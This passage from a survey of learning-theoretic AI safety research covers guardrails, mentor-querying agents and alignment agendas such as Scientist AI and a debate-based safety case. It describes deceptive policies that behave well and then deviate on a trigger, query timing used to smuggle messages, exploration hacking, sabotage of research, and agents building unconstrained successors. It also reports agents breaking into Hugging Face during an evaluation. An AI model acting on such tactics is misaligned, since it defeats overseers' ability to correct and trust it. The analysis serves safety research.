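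The developer doesn't have to write down a definition of harm, but this approach does need data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave supplying that data to future work. They also expect a neural network to estimate the bound, and an agent under pressure to get its actions approved might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

### The exploding bandit

They tested the guardrails on a game played on a machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn points. A lever's reward is one point for each of those features it has, plus random noise. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories of the hidden list and learns from each reward. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the levers with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps,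 and they ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail.

A guardrail that knew the true theory prevented nearly all explosions when it rejected even small risks. When it allowed risks of up to 10 per cent per step, explosions were common, because 25 steps at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. A guardrail that used the average forecast prevented all explosions with strict thresholds but allowed many with loose ones.

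The results for Proposition 4.5 depended strongly on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail considered few theories, rarely rejected anything and allowed frequent explosions. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like the average forecast, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. Since each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee here unless α is below about 0.001.

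The guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a 50 per cent chance of harm, where an underestimate matters most, large values of α usually led it to underestimate the danger. This experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to the simple average. But it was an easy test for the average, because the true theory was always available with a reasonable prior weight and no theory predicted well for a while and then deviated.

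### Theory from 2026

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, which would use a predictor with no goals of its own as a guardrail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it. If withholding carries a risk of one in a million and the designer allows a tenfold increase in the odds, the guardrail blocks any answer with a predicted risk above about ten in a million.

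A bound for an ideal Bayesian doesn't rule out that training would produce a dangerous predictor instead, so they also bound the chance of that. They group possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the parameters are chosen at random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C·R. If R were 10^(-12) and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

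They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. No one has measured either number. Hubinger's concern about which of several equally good networks gradient descent will find applies to C. The theorem also uses the Bayesian posterior, not the true probabilities, to measure danger, so it offers no protection if deceptive hypotheses hold most of the posterior weight and predict that a harmful answer is safe.

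Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to a reward-maximizing agent that can hand over to a mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is very large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A mentor acts in its place whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below.

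The safety proof again uses hypotheses that fit all the data until an event E happens and predict a reward of −L forever afterwards. If they hold at least a billionth of the weight when E happens, an L of about two billion is enough to bring the expected value down to −1. The agent avoids actions with such a low value, so with a large enough L it never causes a simple event that no mentor has caused before. The weight of these hypotheses depends only on how hard E is to describe, whereas in the 2020 version of the argument it also depended on how complex the true environment was.

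The expected number of times the agent hands over for safety is at most L·ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. If γ is 0.99, the true hypothesis has weight w = 2^(-100) and L is two billion, the limit is about 14 trillion. That is still far too many for people to handle, but it grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, while the limit for the 2021 imitator grows at least with the fourth power of 1/w. If a simple event takes ten more bits to describe, L has to be about a thousand times larger, and so the limit is too.

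The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times to learn from them, and in the long run it does at least as well as the best of them at almost every step. The mentors' share of control falls slowly. On the schedule Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, with the same γ, mentors would still act about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and 4 per cent around the trillionth.

No computer can run the agent exactly, and nobody has tested an approximation. The agent also treats good and bad surprises alike, so it may be unable to bring about a simple, beneficial event that requires superhuman performance. More capable mentors might help, but they must never cause the catastrophe themselves, even when they take over in a situation that the agent created. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

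## From 2024: asking for help when errors cannot be undone

Most of the guarantees in the previous sections depend on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which nobody knows how to estimate for a real person. Benjamin Plaut, Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, give guarantees that depend instead on how complex the mentor's policy could be. Their agent asks for help when its situation is too unlike those in which it has seen the mentor act.

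### Multiplying the chances

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees an input at each step and either acts or queries a mentor, whose policy is fixed but need not be perfect. The payoff of an action is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over its whole life is therefore the product of its payoffs. Learning theorists usually add payoffs instead, which gives very different results, as the table shows for a life of 10,000 steps.

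| Risk of catastrophe | Sum of payoffs | Product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 at every step | 9,900 | 2 × 10^(-44) |
| 1 in 10,000 at every step | 9,999 | 37% |
| 1 in a million at every step | 9,999.99 | 99% |
| None, except for one step of certain catastrophe | 9,999 | 0 |

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor to approach zero as the planned lifetime, T, grows. A longer life can bring less total risk because the designer fixes T in advance and makes the agent more cautious when T is large.

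The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

### Why rare queries can fail

The agent can learn about inputs it hasn't asked about only if they are related to inputs it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume a relation they call local generalization. If the mentor takes an action on one input, taking that action on a similar input is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do there. The difference in payoff is at most L times the distance between the two inputs, where L is a constant.

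This isn't enough by itself. They prove that if the share of steps on which an algorithm queries the mentor goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. The result still holds when the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each decides which of two actions is safe throughout that section. The other action is safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises towards the middle, where it peaks at L/(2f). Payoffs never change abruptly, but an answer about one section gives no information about the next.

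Suppose L is 1 and the agent has 100 million steps but only 10,000 queries.

| Sections | Share the agent can ask about | Largest risk from one wrong action | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | All | 1 in 20,000 | 100% |
| 1 million | 1% | 1 in 2 million | About 4 in a million |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 1 in 200 million | 88% |

With a million sections, the agent has to guess in almost all of them and makes about 50 million errors, each with an average risk of one in four million. With far fewer sections, it could ask about all of them, and with far more, the errors would be almost harmless. The proof therefore uses a number of sections between the number of queries and the number of steps. In the published version, Plaut and colleagues summarize the result as a choice between querying at a linear rate and near-certain catastrophe.

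In Christiano's 2021 example, one fatal decision was hidden among many harmless ones. Here the agent fails by taking tiny risks too often, even though no single error matters much.

### How complex the mentor's policy can be

The construction works because the mentor's policy may follow any pattern of coin tosses. Plaut and colleagues avoid it by limiting the class of possible policies, using two standard measures for policies that answer yes or no.

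In the construction, the VC dimension (the largest number of inputs the policies can label in every possible way) equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as T grows.

The Littlestone dimension of a policy class is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on every learner that doesn't randomize. The adversary picks each question after seeing the learner's earlier guesses, but at least one policy in the class must fit all the correct answers.

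The VC and Littlestone dimensions can differ greatly. For example, policies that answer yes above some hidden number between 0 and 1 have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can answer yes to 0.3 and no to 0.6. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because the adversary can always ask about the middle of the remaining interval and declare the learner's guess wrong. If the hidden number is a whole number from 1 to a million, the Littlestone dimension is 19.

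The positive theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension with "smooth" inputs. Inputs are smooth if the adversary chooses only the probability distribution from which each input is drawn, and no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. If σ is 0.01, the next input lands in a region covering a millionth of the space with probability at most one in 10,000. This stops the adversary from continually aiming at ever smaller intervals.

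A class of N policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most log2 N, by the halving argument. The dimension therefore plays much the same role as log2(1/w) did for mixtures. But no policy needs more prior weight than any other, so deceptive policies cannot benefit from a favorable prior ratio. The drawback is that the bound depends on the whole class, even if the mentor's policy is simple. For networks with a billion 16-bit parameters, the dimension could be as high as 16 billion.

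### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent keeps a weight for each policy in a finite selection that approximates the class. At each step it draws one policy according to these weights, then finds the nearest earlier query on which the mentor took the action that the policy proposes. If the distance to that query exceeds a threshold r, the agent queries the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also queries at random steps and reduces the weights of policies that got the answer wrong.

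The weights, which follow a standard method called Hedge, limit the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits how much the agent loses from each one. If the agent acts, the mentor has taken the same action in a situation within distance r of the current one, so by local generalization the agent loses at most L·r compared with the mentor. The product of payoffs falls short by at most the sum of the shortfalls at each step, so the regret is at most the number of mistakes times L·r.

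In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) generalize the proof to other learning methods, which makes a worked example easy. Suppose there are a million policies, two actions, inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a lifetime of a billion steps. A learner that saw every correct answer would make at most 19 mistakes. One that checks a random 1 per cent of steps would make at most 1,900 on average, a limit a hundred times higher. If r is one millionth, these mistakes add at most 0.19 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

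The random checks take ten million queries. The agent also queries when an input is unfamiliar. If the mentor then takes the proposed action, the input is more than r away from every earlier query with that action, and there is room for only about a million such inputs per action. If the mentor takes a different action, the proposal was one of the 1,900 mistakes. The total is about 12 million queries, or 1.2 per cent of steps.

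These figures would be the same if 999,999 of the million policies were deceptive. The KWIK learner, which acts only when all remaining hypotheses agree, would still do better in this example, with at most 999,999 queries and no errors. But with 2^100 policies its limit rises to about 10^30 queries. The other agent makes hardly any more queries, and the limit on its mistakes rises only to 10,000, which adds at most one percentage point of risk.

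An adversary can force an unlimited number of mistakes about a hidden number, but local generalization ensures that most of them do little harm. For policies of this kind, Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm, which works even if the adversary chooses every input. It divides the line into cells, asks for help once in each, and splits a cell in two after using it a certain number of times. The adversary can cause more mistakes only by choosing inputs closer to the hidden number, where both actions are almost equally safe. With L = 1, 100 million steps and a million starting cells, the agent makes at most five million queries and has a regret of at most 0.0004.

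The general bounds are much weaker when an input has many features. With n features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 paper bounds the regret by T^(-1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries by T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The 2025 version balances the two differently, so the regret and the share of steps with a query both fall as T^(-1/(2n+2)).

| Features | Regret and share of queries when T is a billion | T needed to bring both to 1% |
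|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 3% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 39% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 90% | 10^404 |

The number of features matters so much because the agent has to cover the space of inputs with queries. With ten features, dividing each one's range into tenths produces ten billion cells. By contrast, the agent of Ebtekar and Cohen fails to match its best mentor at only about T^(2/3) of its first T steps, regardless of the number of features. However, no computer can run that agent exactly.

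### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. The 2025 paper therefore extends the result to Markov decision processes. In these, every action earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Some actions are irreversible, the agent is never restarted, and there may be infinitely many states.

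Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn by acting in its place from the same starting state. An agent that falls into a trap, the kind Kosoy's delegative agents avoid, therefore accumulates regret for the rest of its life.

This regret has two parts. Suppose the mentor would earn 900 on his own course, and 895 if he chose the actions in the states that the agent reaches. The agent earns 893 in those states, so it loses 5 by reaching worse states and 2 by choosing worse actions.

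The distance test limits both parts. Local generalization now also applies to what happens next, so when the agent deviates from the mentor on a familiar input, it shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most L·r. Let R be the limit on the sum of these shifts, which is the number of mistakes multiplied by L·r, as before. At any step, the agent's chance of being in any given group of states differs from the mentor's by at most R. Worse states can therefore reduce total reward by at most T·R over the agent's life, and worse actions by at most another R if rewards also satisfy local generalization. In the worked example, R is 0.0019, so the agent loses at most about 0.0019 of reward per step.

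The algorithm needs no changes for this. Because the agent never observes payoffs, its behaviour can't depend on what they represent, and a single guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. An agent that avoids all catastrophes in this sense must stay close to what the mentor would have achieved, although avoiding one particular catastrophe would not guarantee high reward.

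Total regret and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is only slightly slower than T when n is large. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, but it works only with finitely many states and hypotheses. This agent can handle infinitely many of both, but the theorem guarantees only that it will nearly match its mentor.

Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It has to measure distances between states perfectly, be given the class of policies in advance and observe everything relevant about its situation. They suggest starting with recordings of the mentor, so the agent wouldn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

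### Learning without a mentor

There may not be enough people to supervise every system. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can follow a policy it learned earlier or do nothing. Doing nothing earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The agent observes these rewards with some noise. The policy's reward changes only gradually with the input and is positive for the most familiar input.

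Liaw and Plaut show that the agent must be cautious from the start. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that tries the policy on its first input, whatever that is, can have infinite expected loss. But if all inputs are very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out whether the policy works, and no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero.

Their algorithm acts only within a radius of ln T around the most familiar input. It divides this region into small cells and follows the policy in each until the rewards there show that the policy is harmful. When T is a million steps, the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 a single trial loses at most about 14, which the agent can make up over its life. They concede that an error in this model is irreparable only for a fixed T, since a long enough life could compensate for any loss. This differs from death or extinction,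 which cannot be compensated for later.

The method also offers little protection against a deceptive policy. It assumes that the average reward depends only on the input, but such a policy could behave well in a cell a thousand times and then deviate there.

### Deviations on familiar inputs

With a mentor, the distance test can stop a deviation without relying on any hypothesis. Suppose a deceptive policy has nearly all the weight and proposes opening a dam's floodgates in light drizzle. The mentor has never opened them in similar weather, so the agent queries the mentor. The test catches this because it considers the proposed action as well as the input. A detector that checks only for unusual inputs would let the policy act, because light drizzle is common.

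A secret signal therefore doesn't defeat the test by itself. In Hubinger's example, a network deviates when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. The primes can trigger the deviation, but the action still has to be one that the mentor took on a similar input.

The test fails when the mentor's usual action has become dangerous for a reason that the distance leaves out. Suppose the mentor has often opened the gates in heavy rain, and the distance depends only on rainfall and water level. Today people are working in the riverbed. The deceptive policy proposes opening the gates, and the agent doesn't ask because the situation looks familiar. Local generalization is false for this distance, so the theorem doesn't apply.

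Plaut and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which the risk of cancer rises abruptly once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. They argue that a good encoding would not treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot as similar. The agent needs distances that reflect this encoding, but not the encoding itself. Neural networks may not provide such distances. In the experiment with the moved coin, the agent's features didn't represent the coin, so the agent had little reason to ask for help as it ran past the coin.

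*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states the difficulty more generally. It takes any condition that holds throughout training but not at deployment, and calls a response "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous afterwards. As with *steady* and *turn*, the training data fit "safe" and "saferous" equally well. The distance test can handle a saferous policy in the class because it checks the policy's proposals against the mentor's actions, but it can't handle a saferous world, where the mentor's old answers become dangerous while the inputs look the same.

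Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Plaut and colleagues prove that if every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, no algorithm that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps can guarantee safety, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

Christiano's example also requires many queries under local generalization. If a wrong action is certainly fatal and the mentor's is perfectly safe, the nearest input on which the mentor takes that wrong action must be at least 1/L away. With a small enough threshold, the agent will therefore query before making the fatal error. But if there are a million such decisions, all far apart, it will query at every one.

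## 2016 to 2026: what alignment research agendas have asked of online learning

Since 2016, several research programmes have tried to use guarantees like these in plans for safe AI. Some plans need a limit on total error, some on the worst single error, and some on the number of queries.

### MIRI's 2016 agenda

In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its team would work mainly on a new machine learning agenda for at least a year. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) then listed eight open problems. The first, inductive ambiguity identification, is to build a learner that detects when its training data don't determine the answer and asks a person only in those cases.

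They illustrate it with an old story about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The pictures of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network learned to measure brightness. A learner that still considered both explanations possible would ask for help when it saw an American tank in sunshine.

Taylor and colleagues wanted a guarantee that after some period the system makes "zero significant mistakes". Most statistical methods provide weaker guarantees. Conformal prediction, for example, gives a set of answers that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time, but in this setting even one error could be too many. The KWIK rule came closest, but efficient versions existed only for simple collections of hypotheses, and the rule requires realizability. One extension tolerates some violations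 of that assumption, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when every hypothesis is linear.

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) describes an unfinished attempt to use a weaker assumption. The learner has a prior Q over possible labellings of the inputs, while the true labelling is drawn from a different, unknown prior P. The "grain of truth" assumption is that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every labelling f. An event with probability p under Q therefore has probability at most k·p under P, so k plays the same role as the reciprocal of the truth's prior weight. If k is a million, the learner can keep the real risk below 1 per cent by keeping the risk under its own prior below one in 100 million. Early results were promising for online supervised learning.

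The AAMLS agenda didn't last, and MIRI's staff mostly came to think that its problems weren't tractable enough to be a main focus. *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* gives one researcher's reasons for leaving it. By 2024, MIRI had turned towards policy and outreach. In the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one reader welcomed the change and thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve the technical problems in time.

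### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy set out her agenda in 2018. She wants regret bounds that hold even in worlds with traps. Her delegative agents were a step towards this, but they depend on an advisor who never enters a trap.

A critic asked where such an advisor would come from. Suppose the agent is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and hands control to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. The advisor may act sanely when left alone, but not in a situation the agent has created. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of his reasoning. He wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so an agent that stays within what he might do would have to write the explanation first. She had not yet turned this idea into a theorem.

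Her later work, infra-Bayesianism, weakens the realizability assumption. A hypothesis may describe only some features of the world, and the agent prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. The theory concerns idealized agents and doesn't yet give a method for training a neural network safely.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since sponsored learning theory as a research area of its Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory* gives as the reason that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting.

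### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, distinguished situations where continued training is enough from those where it isn't. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over long periods counts. If the AI begins to behave badly, its developers collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. This works only if AI systems can't quickly seize resources or corrupt the training process. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can do irreversible harm.

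Christiano's goal is for the AI to lose at most on the order of ρk√T over T decisions, compared with an aligned model. Here ρ is the most that one decision can change the total value, assuming the AI behaves well from then on, and k is the delay, in decisions, before training takes new data into account. If ρ is £10, k is 100 and T is a million, the bound is £1 million, ignoring constants, or £1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 10p per decision. But if one decision can destroy £10 million, the bound for a million decisions is £1 trillion.

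His argument amounts to comparing a series of imaginary histories. In the first, an aligned model makes every decision. In the second, the actual AI makes the first decision and the aligned model makes the rest. In the third, the actual AI makes the first two, and so on. Consecutive histories differ only in who makes one decision, so their values differ by at most ρ, and these differences add up to the total loss. Training can reduce each difference if the objective measures it correctly. The addition also works for irreversible decisions, but then ρ is so large that the bound is useless.

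Christiano's argument therefore requires a good objective as well as low stakes. It also requires gradient descent to keep the loss proportional to √T. The proof that it does so assumes a convex loss function (one shaped roughly like a bowl), which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them anyway, and said the experiments he knew of were consistent with this.

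A Bayesian learner could do better than √T if the truth is realizable and deterministic. In the earlier example of a million deceptive hypotheses that deviate half at a time, each group could now keep deviating until the next update eliminates it. A learner that follows the majority would then make about 20 × k wrong choices, however large T is. With k = 100 and £10 per error, that is at most about 2,000 errors and a loss of £20,000.

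An AI can do harm even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. Things could still get worse through a thousand small steps that people don't understand. More training wouldn't prevent this if the objective scored each step as an improvement.

### Demski's prospectus

Christiano admitted that he could define low stakes but didn't quite know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, written the same year, Demski looked for an argument that would cover catastrophes. He wanted to show that training won't select a model that behaves well until deployment and then competently pursues something else.

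One approach is to penalize slow programs, in the hope of excluding elaborate planning. Demski replies that if a deceptive program needs a long calculation before it can act, such as cracking a password, it can do a little at each step, so a stricter speed limit only delays the deviation.

He also criticized learners that act only when their leading hypotheses agree, as Cohen's imitator does. He objected that running many models takes a lot of computation and that the models may share errors. He also doubted that the truth would be among the leading hypotheses. By what he called a conservative estimate, a list would need 10^100 hypotheses to include an exact copy of his brain.

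Demski thought the most serious problem was that deceptive hypotheses can control when the learner asks for help. They might make a self-driving car ask in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, or when the person is likely to answer badly. Limiting the number of queries doesn't solve this, because their timing can also carry a message. A thousand queries can be placed among a billion decisions in more than 2^21,000 ways, so the timing could in principle encode about 2,700 characters of text.

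Developers also cannot keep the learner somewhere safe until it has finished querying. A short program can count to an enormous number before it first deviates, and the largest such number grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so the last query could come at any time. Kosoy's 2021 algorithm avoids these difficulties only by assuming that it is always safe to query.

Demski meant the prospectus as an outline for a longer survey of possible safety arguments. In 2025 he helped Wyeth develop a plan that relies on imitation and advice.

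### A safety case that depends on continued training

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) accept the restriction to low stakes and describe a deployment that would satisfy it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper that would have taken people a week or two. The developers then reset the datacentre.

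They would train the agent through debate. Two copies of a model argue over an answer, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that copy. The safety case has four steps:

- Training has taught both copies to play close to their best possible strategies.
- Anyone who plays that well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps that fraction below a limit ε during deployment.
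- Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the third step, a debate scores every answer and action, and the developers retrain the model at regular intervals. For the last step, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is the worst possible one, as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and ε is 0.1 per cent, the company must be able to withstand ten such errors.

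The finished paper must pass several debates in a row. If each debate misses one flawed paper in ten and the errors are independent, only one flawed paper in a thousand passes three debates. But more debates won't help with a flaw that the judge consistently misses.

A model could also defeat the argument through exploration hacking, which means never trying certain winning strategies in training so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. Their argument also requires judges without large systematic errors, and they don't think anyone can currently make a strong case of this kind. Pfau (2025) explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* how AISI uses such gaps to divide the work into smaller problems that researchers can tackle in parallel.

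The datacentre's security needs separate evidence, especially since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The third step fails when the stakes are high, because retraining comes after the error. In that case, Buhl and colleagues would need a guarantee that the model isn't pretending to be aligned.

### Scientist AI

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Scientist AI's guardrail is meant to block harmful actions before they happen, so the plan requires a limit on the worst single error. The risk allowed per action must also fall as the number of actions rises. The plan also depends on a trained network being as cautious as the Bayesian predictor in the theorems.

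### Chains of imitation

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues suggested that an AI could aim to do what a trusted person would have done if given time to think. They worried that this might not work for difficult tasks, because imitating an engineer could require a detailed psychological model and be harder than learning engineering directly.

Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification as a way to go beyond one person's abilities. A person first trains a weak AI, then uses several copies of it as assistants (amplification). A new AI learns to imitate the person and the assistants working together (distillation). Copies of the new AI become the next set of assistants, and the process repeats.

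Queries can multiply along such a chain. Suppose that at each level the person consults ten copies of the previous imitator, and every imitator has the same chance of querying. If that chance is 1 per cent, a decision at any level needs about 0.01 human answers on average. If it is 20 per cent, each query leads to an average of two more at the level below, and a decision at the tenth level needs about 205 human answers. The risk of losing the truth also accumulates: if each of ten imitators has at most a 1 per cent chance of dropping it from the top set, the chance that at least one does so is at most 10 per cent. The imitation theorems don't cover whether a person with ten AI assistants is as safe as that person alone.

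Wyeth's plan, *adversarially robust augmentation and distillation*, replaces the assistants with a separately trained advisor slightly more capable than the person. A protocol determines which advice the person may use, and a proof should guarantee that using that advice does no harm on average. An imitator then learns to act like the person and advisor together, and replaces the person in the next round.

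One of his examples is a choice between $6 and a bet that pays $10 if a code chosen at random from ten hides a winning number. Only the advisor can crack any of the codes. If it cracks seven and all are winners, the bet is worth at least $7. If it reveals only five winners, the bet may be worth $5, because the advisor could be concealing five losers. But if the remaining five are too hard even for the advisor to crack, it can't have known which to conceal. Each of those five then has an even chance of winning, and the bet is worth $7.50.

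The last step needs a limit on how much the advisor can compute. Wyeth later doubted the plan partly because of this requirement, since a language model may have stored the results of a vast amount of computation during pretraining. He still considers the plan a useful simplification of the alignment problem. Even before he had these doubts, he put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25 per cent if people did everything right.

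A critic questioned whether imitation can reproduce the way people learn over months. He imagined a network trained on records of a chess program as it improved from beginner to grandmaster, and doubted that imitation alone would let the network keep improving to far above human level. Developers could add another method of continual learning, but then the argument that imitation is safe would no longer apply. Wyeth agreed that current methods fall short, but said a faithful enough imitation of a person would also learn as the person does.

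### Which limit each plan needs

| Plan | Total error | Worst single error | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2016 agenda | | No significant error after a learning period | Must be few |
| Kosoy's agenda | Must be small compared with the best policy | Must not be a trap | Must be few |
| Christiano's low-stakes setting | Must be small | Small by assumption | |
| Demski's prospectus | | Must be safe even if an adversary picks the moment | Each must be safe |
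| AISI's safety case | Must stay below a fixed rate | Limited by the deployment | |
| Scientist AI | | Must be unlikely for every action | |
| Wyeth's plan | Must stay small over all rounds | Advice must do no harm on average | |

Christiano's setting and AISI's safety case can use a limit on total error directly, because something other than the learner keeps each error small. Both also need feedback on every decision, which people could not provide at scale. AISI's simulated judge would make this feasible, but a systematic error in the judge would affect both the training and the checks.
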